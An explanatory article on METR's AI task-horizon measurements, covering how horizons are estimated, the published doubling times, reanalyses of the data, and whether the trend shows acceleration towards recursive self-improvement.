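# METR's AI task-horizon series as a measure of accelerating progress

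## What a task horizon is and how METR estimates it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous those abilities might become. Since March 2025 it has published estimates of AI agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that METR predicts the agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR plots these estimates against the models' release dates, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the result the most famous chart in AI.

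*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method and reported the first results, for models from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about 50 minutes. That is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or one about every seven months, and the models in between lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A later version of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adds OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and estimates that the frontier's time horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues noted that the pace may have picked up since 2024, and later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. According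 to Lee's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February 2026.

"The frontier" here means the models at or near the highest capability available when they are released. METR fits its trend line only to these, so a weaker model released later does not lower it.

METR built the measure with a particular danger in mind. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, said on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that METR worries most about AI systems taking over much of the work of AI research and driving very fast progress. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner, and that model takes on still more of the work. Such a loop would need skill in software engineering and machine-learning research, and METR's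 tasks lean heavily towards both. Rein also gave a practical reason for choosing these tasks, which is that a computer program can check the answers.

### Why length is the scale

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Scores start low and rise for a year or two until they reach the maximum, when researchers write a harder benchmark. No single test is both easy enough for GPT-2 to score on and hard enough to challenge a model from 2025, so anyone describing six years of progress had to judge for themselves how much harder the newer tests were. Rein told AXRP that the project was looking for a y-axis. Human working time provides one, because it can measure both a trivial language question that takes a person a few seconds and a programming task that takes a day. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*,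 calls it a common currency for very different kinds of task.

By early 2025, models were beating experts on exam questions but could not be trusted to do a modest office job unsupervised. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement of the paper, suggests that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with knowing how to do any single step. If so, models should fail more often on longer tasks, and they did. The models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation between tasks in average success across all the models they tested.

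Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected to Rein that time is a strange proxy for difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation if you know how, but most people would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to exclude difficulty that comes from needing background knowledge, because models have plenty of that knowledge and existing benchmarks already test for it with ever more specialised questions. He hoped to get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires, though METR's attempts to count actions directly had not yielded much. He also said that METR had by no means tried every alternative.

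The main reason to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people is that this works, though only on average. Ord points out that some tasks are far from the trend. Models still struggle with simple spatial reasoning that takes people moments, while an AI can quickly do other jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

### From working times to a horizon

METR starts with how long people take to complete a set of tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, ranging from about a second to about 30 hours. They include identifying which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), fixing the faulty input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and, among the longest, writing custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading program run 30 times faster (8 hours). METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,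 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update in November 2026, which adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times them to get a human baseline for each task. The original paper uses more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Where several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because completion times tend to differ by multiples, and one very slow worker should not dominate the result. For 21 tasks without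 usable baselines, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

METR excludes failed human attempts from the calculation. Rein defended this to AXRP by saying that a failure is ambiguous, since the person may have lacked a particular tool, got bored, or given up early to move on to a task with a likelier bonus, whereas a success shows that somebody can do the task in that time. But if half the people who try a task fail, it is probably longer than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with failures taken into account and found that the models' horizons were 28–47% higher, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is a pseudonymous forum post without formal review, although its author has published the code.

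Then the agents attempt the same tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step as an agent. The model reads the instructions, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, until it submits an answer or reaches its limit on text or time. METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability before running agents on the larger test set. Because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on another, METR runs it several times on each task. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page with the running estimates, gives the current number as six.

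METR counts each run as either a success or a failure. Many tasks already have a pass-or-fail result. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On the eight-hour research-engineering tasks, for example, the agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

That leaves, for every agent, a long list of task lengths with a success rate beside each. METR fits a logistic curve to the list, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

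p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and b are chosen so that the curve fits the agent's record as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use base 2, which changes only the size of b and means that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by b.

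Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can usually do the rest. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a time horizon h of 4 hours and a slope b of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon. Multiplying 2 by the slope gives 1.2, so the agent's predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the 1.2 becomes −1.2 and the predicted chance falls to about 23%.

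| Length of task for a person | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | at the horizon | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |
| 64 hours | 4 doublings longer | 8% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, read at a success rate of 80%. For p to reach 0.8, b (log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 4 hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, here by a factor of five. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of four to six times in real models, which corresponds to a slope between roughly 0.54 and 0.69, so the made-up agent's slope is fairly typical.

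### How far to trust the curve

Success rates may not follow exactly this curve. Ord examined a simpler model, in which an agent has the same risk of making a fatal mistake for each minute of human work in the task. Success would then decay exponentially with task length, and h would be the half-life. For the 4-hour agent above, this model predicts 84% success on the 1-hour task and only 6% on the 16-hour one. It also predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the measured gap between the two is wider. Rein told AXRP that the logistic curve did fit METR's data better, perhaps because the suite mixes tasks with different failure rates, but he wasn't sure whether the better fit outweighed the simplicity of the constant-risk model.

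Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI grows with human time, without METR's assumption that every doubling adds the same amount. They found that the relationship is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to METR's straight line. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. If they are right, much of the rise from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes (March 2023) to o1's horizon of about 40 minutes (OpenAI, December 2024) required relatively little improvement.

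METR estimates each model's horizon from its task results alone, without using its release date. It then fits an exponential trend across models, as a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon plotted against release date. The procedure does not force the points to fall on that line.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. Models tend to solve and fail the same tasks (the average correlation between them is about 0.73), so a suite of tasks that were easy for their length would raise every model's horizon together and leave the doubling time about the same. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach a given length only 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or a little under two years at seven months per doubling. The paper's central extrapolation for a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, was mid-2029. A mistake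 about the trend's future course would matter far more, and Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty is about that and about whether the tasks resemble real work.

### What a horizon does not mean

The chart is easy to misread, and METR addresses the most common mistakes on the same page. The hours in an eight-hour time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise and look things up. Developers also advertise running times, which adds to the confusion. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in late 2025 that its AI could work on its own for more than 30 hours, while METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period, was 4 hours and 50 minutes. Both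 figures can be correct, because Anthropic's is a running time and METR's is a measure of task difficulty.

An agent cannot reach a long horizon by completing many short tasks. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish within the hour. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

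A two-hour horizon applies to the kinds of task in the suite, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Marcus responds to an estimate of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He argues that the figure is no evidence that the model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

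The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every run, it would succeed six times in a row on only one task in 64. Whether a model can do a particular two-hour job therefore depends mostly on the kind of job, which the horizon doesn't take into account. If the model fails once, it will often fail again on a retry.

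Marcus's main complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't address reliability, which he argues is what has held these systems back. He has a point about the level of performance, since METR's own 80% horizons are several times shorter than its 50% horizons. But the 80% figures do not show slower progress. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. The illustrative agent with the 4-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of little more than one minute. To measure that, METR would need a great many very short tasks with almost no faults, since a single broken task could spoil a near-perfect record. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, but it has no measurements at 99% to confirm that.

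## The doubling time and what would count as acceleration

AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is tapering off or speeding up, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. They can't determine which from the steepness of the curve. A chart of time horizons can show a high level, steady exponential growth or acceleration, and these are easily confused.

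Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is high, but a single horizon doesn't show how fast horizons are growing. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. With a doubling time of seven months, a one-hour horizon becomes two hours after 7 months, four hours after 14 and eight hours after 21. The last doubling adds four times as many hours as the first, but the doubling time hasn't changed. Acceleration means that the doubling time falls, for example from seven months for the first doubling to five for the second and three for the third.

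In symbols, steady exponential growth is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm of h is log₂ h₀ + t/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. This is why a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means exponential progress, as Lee reminds his readers, while acceleration would bend the line upward. On an ordinary axis, every exponential curve seems to take off near its right-hand edge, wherever that edge happens to be.

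If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) each year, so halving D squares the yearly factor. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. Over two years, the horizon grows 13-fold at the slower rate and roughly 300-fold at the faster one.

Companies could produce steady exponential growth in task horizons without any help from AI, just by multiplying their computing power and research effort by a constant factor every year. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should shorten the doubling time, and keep shortening it as long as the loop gains strength.

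### Exponential and faster-than-exponential curves

METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either of the others. A hyperbola, which has the form h = A / (T − t), describes a runaway feedback loop in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the horizon h becomes infinite at a fixed future date T. If T is four years away, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months.

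METR also gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of a logistic curve is so close to an exponential that tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. Fitting a hyperbola presents much the same problem, because a few recent points largely determine the date T.

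METR's comparison ends in March 2025, before the release of most of the models that later made the trend look faster. Also, none of its three curves is an exponential that switches once to a shorter doubling time and stays there, which would appear as a kink in a straight line on a log scale. Such a kink would be a one-time acceleration. A new training method could cause it, and the timing is suggestive, since OpenAI released o1, which Lee describes as the company's first "reasoning model", in December 2024.

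More recent data have not settled which growth curve the horizons follow. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different curves to METR's enlarged January 2026 data. The curves' scores for predicting results left out of the fit were within about six points of each other, and their calibration was nearly identical, but their forecasts differ greatly. So the data can support a statement like "horizons have recently doubled about every four months" without showing whether the next doubling will take three, four or six months.

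A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, argues that METR's choice of a fixed success rate hides faster progress. People also fail more often on long tasks, so the post compares models with human performance instead of holding them to 50% at every length. Using a stronger set of human workers moves its estimate of when models reach human level only from early to late 2026. But on this measure, a model that matched people at every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must get steeper as models approach parity, even if they improve at a constant rate. That bend, which can produce figures as absurd as the one in the title, should not by itself be read as a speed-up in AI development.

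### The published doubling times

Most of the published doubling times come from METR's January 2026 update, which introduced TH1.1, an enlarged version of the original task suite, TH1. The latest comes from the November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives that figure as roughly 3.6 months and credits The Information, a technology news outlet. The growth factors in the table are calculated with the formula above.

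| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, TH1 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 days | 3.4× (2.9–4.6×) |
| METR, TH1 | since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6× (3.1–4.8×) |
| METR, TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | since 2019 | 196 days | none given | 3.6× |
| METR, TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6× (3.3–7.1×) |
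| METR, TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9× (4.8–10.6×) |
| METR, TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | none given | 10× |
| METR, TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17× |
| Kinniment and colleagues, as reported by Faisal | frontier models up to November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | none given | 10× |

METR published the doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days together, using largely the same models, so they are not successive measurements. They differ only in how many of the older models each calculation leaves out. If the trend were perfectly straight, leaving out older models would change the result only through noise, so the shrinking numbers are some evidence that the line bends. They don't show how much it bends, because the answer depends on where you start.

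A doubling time calculated from two models depends on which model it starts from. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes. The implied doubling time is 151 days from the original GPT-4 (March 2023, 3.5 minutes), 116 days from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (3.6 minutes), and 93 days from GPT-4o (May 2024, about 5 minutes). The later starts leave out the period between March and November 2023, when the frontier barely moved. Someone who picks the starting date after looking at the chart can therefore make progress look faster or slower.

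If the flat stretch counts, there is probably still an acceleration, but a smaller one. The implied doubling time is about 220 days from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, to the original GPT-4, and 151 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. On the old tasks, where METR had put GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 289, the same periods give about 200 and 170 days. A good part of the apparent speed-up therefore depends on GPT-4's horizon, which METR revised from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 when it changed the tasks.

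The confidence intervals support the same conclusion. With the old tasks, the interval for models since 2023 (129–211 days) overlaps most of the interval for models since 2019 (162–223 days). With the enlarged suite, the interval since 2023 (107–161 days) falls just below the one since 2019. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. The estimates for models since 2024, which people quote most often as evidence of acceleration, have no published interval. They also rest on few models, since the whole January update included only 11 that were state of the art when released.

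In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026), so estimated recent growth is slightly slower. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4o's did not change, the doubling time between them would rise from 93 days to 99.

November's doubling time of about 110 days is longer than January's 89. At face value, this means that horizons were still growing very fast but the doubling time had stopped falling. The two estimates use different task suites and may use different starting dates, so they show neither that progress slowed during 2026 nor that the doubling time kept falling after January.

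### Why single steps say little

Many readers judge the pace by comparing a new model with the previous record. The doubling time implied by that comparison is the number of days between the two releases divided by the number of doublings, log₂(new horizon / old horizon). Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 51 days before OpenAI released o3. In the January 2026 data, the horizon rose from 60 to 121 minutes between them, or 1.01 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 50 days. The table repeats the calculation for the next two steps and for the same models' values on the old tasks.

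| Step | Days between releases | TH1.1 horizons | Implied doubling time | TH1 horizons | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 60 to 121 minutes | 50 days | 56 to 94 minutes | 68 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 121 to 214 minutes | 137 days | 94 to 138 minutes | 204 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 214 to 320 minutes | 188 days | 138 to 289 minutes | 102 days |

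With the January values, progress appears to slow sharply during 2025, as the doubling time rises from 50 days to 188. With the old values, progress slows and then picks up again. The models are the same in both halves of the table, but METR changed the tasks and the testing software and ran the agents again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%. Over the whole nine months, the two sets of values give nearly the same doubling time, 113 and 115 days.

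Confidence intervals for single models are also wide. METR puts GPT-5's horizon between 117 and 480 minutes. At the bottom of that range GPT-5 would be no better than o3, and at the top the step from o3 would imply a doubling time of 57 days. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because models attempt the same tasks and an unlucky choice of tasks tends to shift their horizons together. Even so, one release is not enough evidence of a change of pace.

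In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee thinks the result did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement was extremely noisy. Lee couldn't tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

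### Two reanalyses

Outside researchers have reanalyzed METR's data to see how much the results depend on its statistical choices. As the previous section describes, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This might explain the speed-up since 2024. Frontier models crossed most of the easier range in the period from GPT-4 to o1, so they may have been improving at the same pace as before, and the scale made their progress look faster.

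Nguyen and Fithian's own results count against this explanation. They also gave every AI a single ability score, based on its results across all tasks. Equal rises in that score mean equal rises in the log-odds of solving any given task, whatever its length. When they rescaled the scores to fit on METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR fits one smooth curve to short and long tasks together, so the flat stretch has little effect on a model's horizon. The bend in METR's trend is therefore also a bend in ability on these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do say that if human time and difficulty diverge in this way, METR's number should no longer be called a time horizon.

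Their corrections matter most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these AIs' estimates move outside METR's original confidence intervals. In cross-validation, where the researchers fit a model to some of the tasks and test it on the others, their methods scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from these AIs. For the strongest AIs, the different methods give nearly the same estimates, and the paper does not dispute the exponential growth.

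It does warn that tasks longer than about 30 hours might include another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. If models entered a flat stretch, their measured horizons could rise sharply without the models improving any faster, and checks based on METR's straight-line assumption would not reveal it. This is a real possibility because the November suite adds much longer tasks.

ErnestScribbler tested a different weakness, METR's treatment of human working times as exactly known. The reanalysis never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. An error in human times as large as the typical difference between workers changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

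ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger workers on its harder tasks, a bias that would change the slope. If the workers on the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast, relative to a typical professional, as those on the one-minute tasks, and the gap grew evenly in between, a typical professional would need 16 hours for the longest tasks. The tasks would then span 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and a doubling time of 196 days would really be about 176. The trend would be faster for old and new models alike, so the bias could create a false acceleration or hide a real one only if it were concentrated at one end of the scale.

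### Equal steps on the chart

Nguyen and Fithian argue that the same multiple can mean more improvement at one point on METR's chart than at another. Gregory Lewis, whom they list among the chart's critics, goes further and objects that AI capability has no good y-axis. To talk about a change of pace, you need an interval scale, such as Celsius for temperature, on which equal steps mean equal amounts of the thing you're measuring. No existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, so these measures can be used to rank models but not to tell how much better one is than another.

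Whether progress accelerated depends on which scale you use. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have horizons of 1, 4 and 64 minutes. The horizon doubled twice in the first year and four times in the second. On some other exam, the same models' scores might rise by the same number of percentage points each year, or by a large amount and then a small one. All these scales put the models in the same order, and that order is all the tests establish about general capability.

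Lewis's objection is clearest if horizon length is itself the measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of a little over five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of twelve. The step between these neighboring versions would then be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5, which few people believe. One possible answer is that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with how difficult it is for both people and AI. Exponential growth in horizons could then reflect steady growth in ability.

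Lewis also suspects that the mix of tasks in METR's suite could account for the bend around 2024. The suite combines very short, one-step tasks with longer tasks that take many steps. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, models improving at a constant rate would seem to speed up when they moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores don't rule this out, since they come from the same mix of tasks.

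Despite this objection, the doubling time of METR's horizon is still a definite quantity, and whether it falls doesn't depend on anyone's view of capability in general. Task length also has a practical meaning that an exam score lacks, because people sell their labor by the hour. But the objection does mean that faster doubling of horizons doesn't by itself show that AI is improving faster in general. An argument about AI research has to connect horizons on these tasks directly to the speed of that research.

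### From the series to an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that capabilities rise far beyond the human level in a short time. Some commentators already see the early stages. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He is responding to METR's study of Anthropic, where the main evidence of acceleration comes from an index of many benchmarks. A reader of the time-horizon chart who draws a similar conclusion relies on six premises:

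1. The tasks matter for AI research. If skill at METR's tasks did little to help anyone build a better model, longer horizons would not bring the next model any sooner.

2. Scores are comparable over time. The trend line connects models tested years apart, so changes to the tasks or the testing software must not favor the later ones.

3. Scores are accurate at the frontier. The newest models decide whether the line bends, and their horizons have the widest confidence intervals.

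4. The series is timely and complete. A chart of public models could miss a speed-up inside the companies. Mowshowitz concedes that from public models alone one could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models make that view untenable.

5. The doubling time has fallen. Fast growth at an unchanged doubling time would not be enough.

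6. AI's own research work caused the fall. More computing power, new training methods or a change in the tasks could also shorten the doubling time. METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A fall in the doubling time is believable only if the scores are comparable and accurate. If either premise fails, the apparent fall could be an artifact, in which case there would be nothing for AI's research work to explain. A gap in the coverage of unreleased models could hide a real acceleration as easily as exaggerate one. Someone can also accept that the doubling time fell in 2024 but doubt that AI had much to do with it.

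Based on the figures so far, the doubling time probably fell at some point after 2023, though the size of the drop depends heavily on the starting date and the tasks. The horizon series does not show that the doubling time has kept falling. A new training method would explain a single drop at least as well as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Even with such a loop, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and AI's contribution to research would have to grow fast enough to make up for that.

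## Which tasks and whose working time the series rests on

The argument that an intelligence explosion is approaching starts from the premise that METR's tasks matter for AI research. To judge that premise, you need to know what the agents have to do and whose working time sets the chart's scale.

### Three sets of tasks

The original suite combines three collections, and the enlarged suite of January 2026 still draws on all of them.

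| Collection | Tasks in the original suite | Length for a person | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff, timed on every task |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | contractors for 76 tasks, estimates for 21 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | a fixed time limit |

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) is a set of single steps that a programmer might take in a day's work. One question asks which of four files, including credentials.txt, is most likely to contain a password. Others ask which team at a company should investigate an alert, or ask the model to fill in a missing word of code. METR wrote these questions because its other tasks were too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They have little influence on the recent trend. Without them, METR found a doubling time of 191 days for models from 2023 to early 2025, close to the 212 days that the first version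 of its paper gave for the trend since 2019 with all tasks included. The 66 questions also belong to only five families, so METR's weighting makes them count for no more than about 18 unrelated tasks.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies nearly all the tasks between one minute and eight hours long. In one 56-minute task, the agent writes a script to convert data from one format to another, after working out the conversion from examples. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that reuses the public part of HCAST, lists other tasks, such as building a basic web server and breaking into a database by inserting commands into its input. One of the hardest HCAST tasks, which Rein described to AXRP, involves a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that condenses any file into a short code. The agent has to find two inputs that produce the same code.

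RE-Bench's problems are the closest to the work of an AI company. In one, the agent gets a language model in which the part that represents its vocabulary has been scrambled, and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as it can. In another, the agent runs small training experiments and uses them to predict the best design for a model with at least 50 times the computing budget.

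Apart from a few general reasoning problems, the suite consists of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. An agent can do every task in the suite by typing text into a command line. None of the original tasks involves working with a colleague.

### The people who set the scale

The people METR times are mostly contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR records their screens to prevent cheating. Each RE-Bench problem counts as eight hours long because contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could, and nobody measured how long the problems take to finish.

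The people METR timed are good at their jobs but new to the task, which makes them take much longer. METR tested this on real issues from one of its own code repositories. It had the maintainers fix several issues, then gave some of the same ones to contractors. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the four issues METR compared, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed at this job in about 30 attempts. None of these models had a horizon above 40 minutes, so the contractor's time predicts the failure well, while the maintainer's time would make it surprising.

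METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. The suite's tasks need less background knowledge than those repository issues, so the gap is probably smaller, but METR still thinks its times are too long for an expert doing equivalent work in a familiar setting. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer could take a quarter to three quarters of the total time.

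For questions about AI research, the relevant workers are engineers at AI companies, who know their own code and are probably faster than METR's contractors. If they were five times faster on tasks of every length, a ten-hour horizon on METR's chart would be two hours of their working time, and the doubling time would be unchanged. But if familiarity helps more on long projects than on short ones, horizons measured in their hours would grow more slowly than METR's. Nobody has properly measured whether it does. Among METR's four issues, the gap in speed was smallest on the one that took contractors longest, but the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

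METR leaves out failed human attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, the contractors succeeded 286 times out of either 454 or 558 attempts (the paper gives both totals), so between 37% and 49% of attempts failed. On the longer tasks, often more than half failed. When METR calculated a horizon for the contractors in the same way as for a model, it was only about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay for eight hours of work per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. Still, by this crude comparison, an AI with an eight-hour horizon would be well ahead of a contractor who has eight hours to spend.

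People fail most often on the hardest tasks, so leaving out failed attempts probably shortens the time estimates for those tasks the most. If so, the newest models have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true trend is faster.

### Tasks that nobody has timed

METR based its estimates for the 21 untimed HCAST tasks on informal test runs and on similar tasks with known times. Rein thought the MD5 problem was one of them.

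*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR estimated the human working time for one task. No contractor had completed the author's task under METR's normal conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the author had recruited. The author and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The author says they reported the hours honestly, but doesn't trust the estimates in general.

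Twenty-one out of 170 is a modest share, but many of the 21 are long tasks. In the enlarged suite, METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. One of the original paper's main authors, in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

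Errors in METR's time estimates for long tasks could change the doubling time considerably. In the January 2026 figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in 273 days, which implies a doubling time of 113 days. If the estimates for long tasks were twice as long as they should be, and this doubled Opus 4.5's horizon but left Sonnet's unchanged, the real horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 160 minutes and the doubling time 193 days, almost exactly the long-run trend. If the estimates were half as long as they should be, the doubling time would be 80 days. A twofold error in guessing the length of a day-long job is plausible, though it would affect the horizon less in practice because METR fits its curve to all the tasks together.

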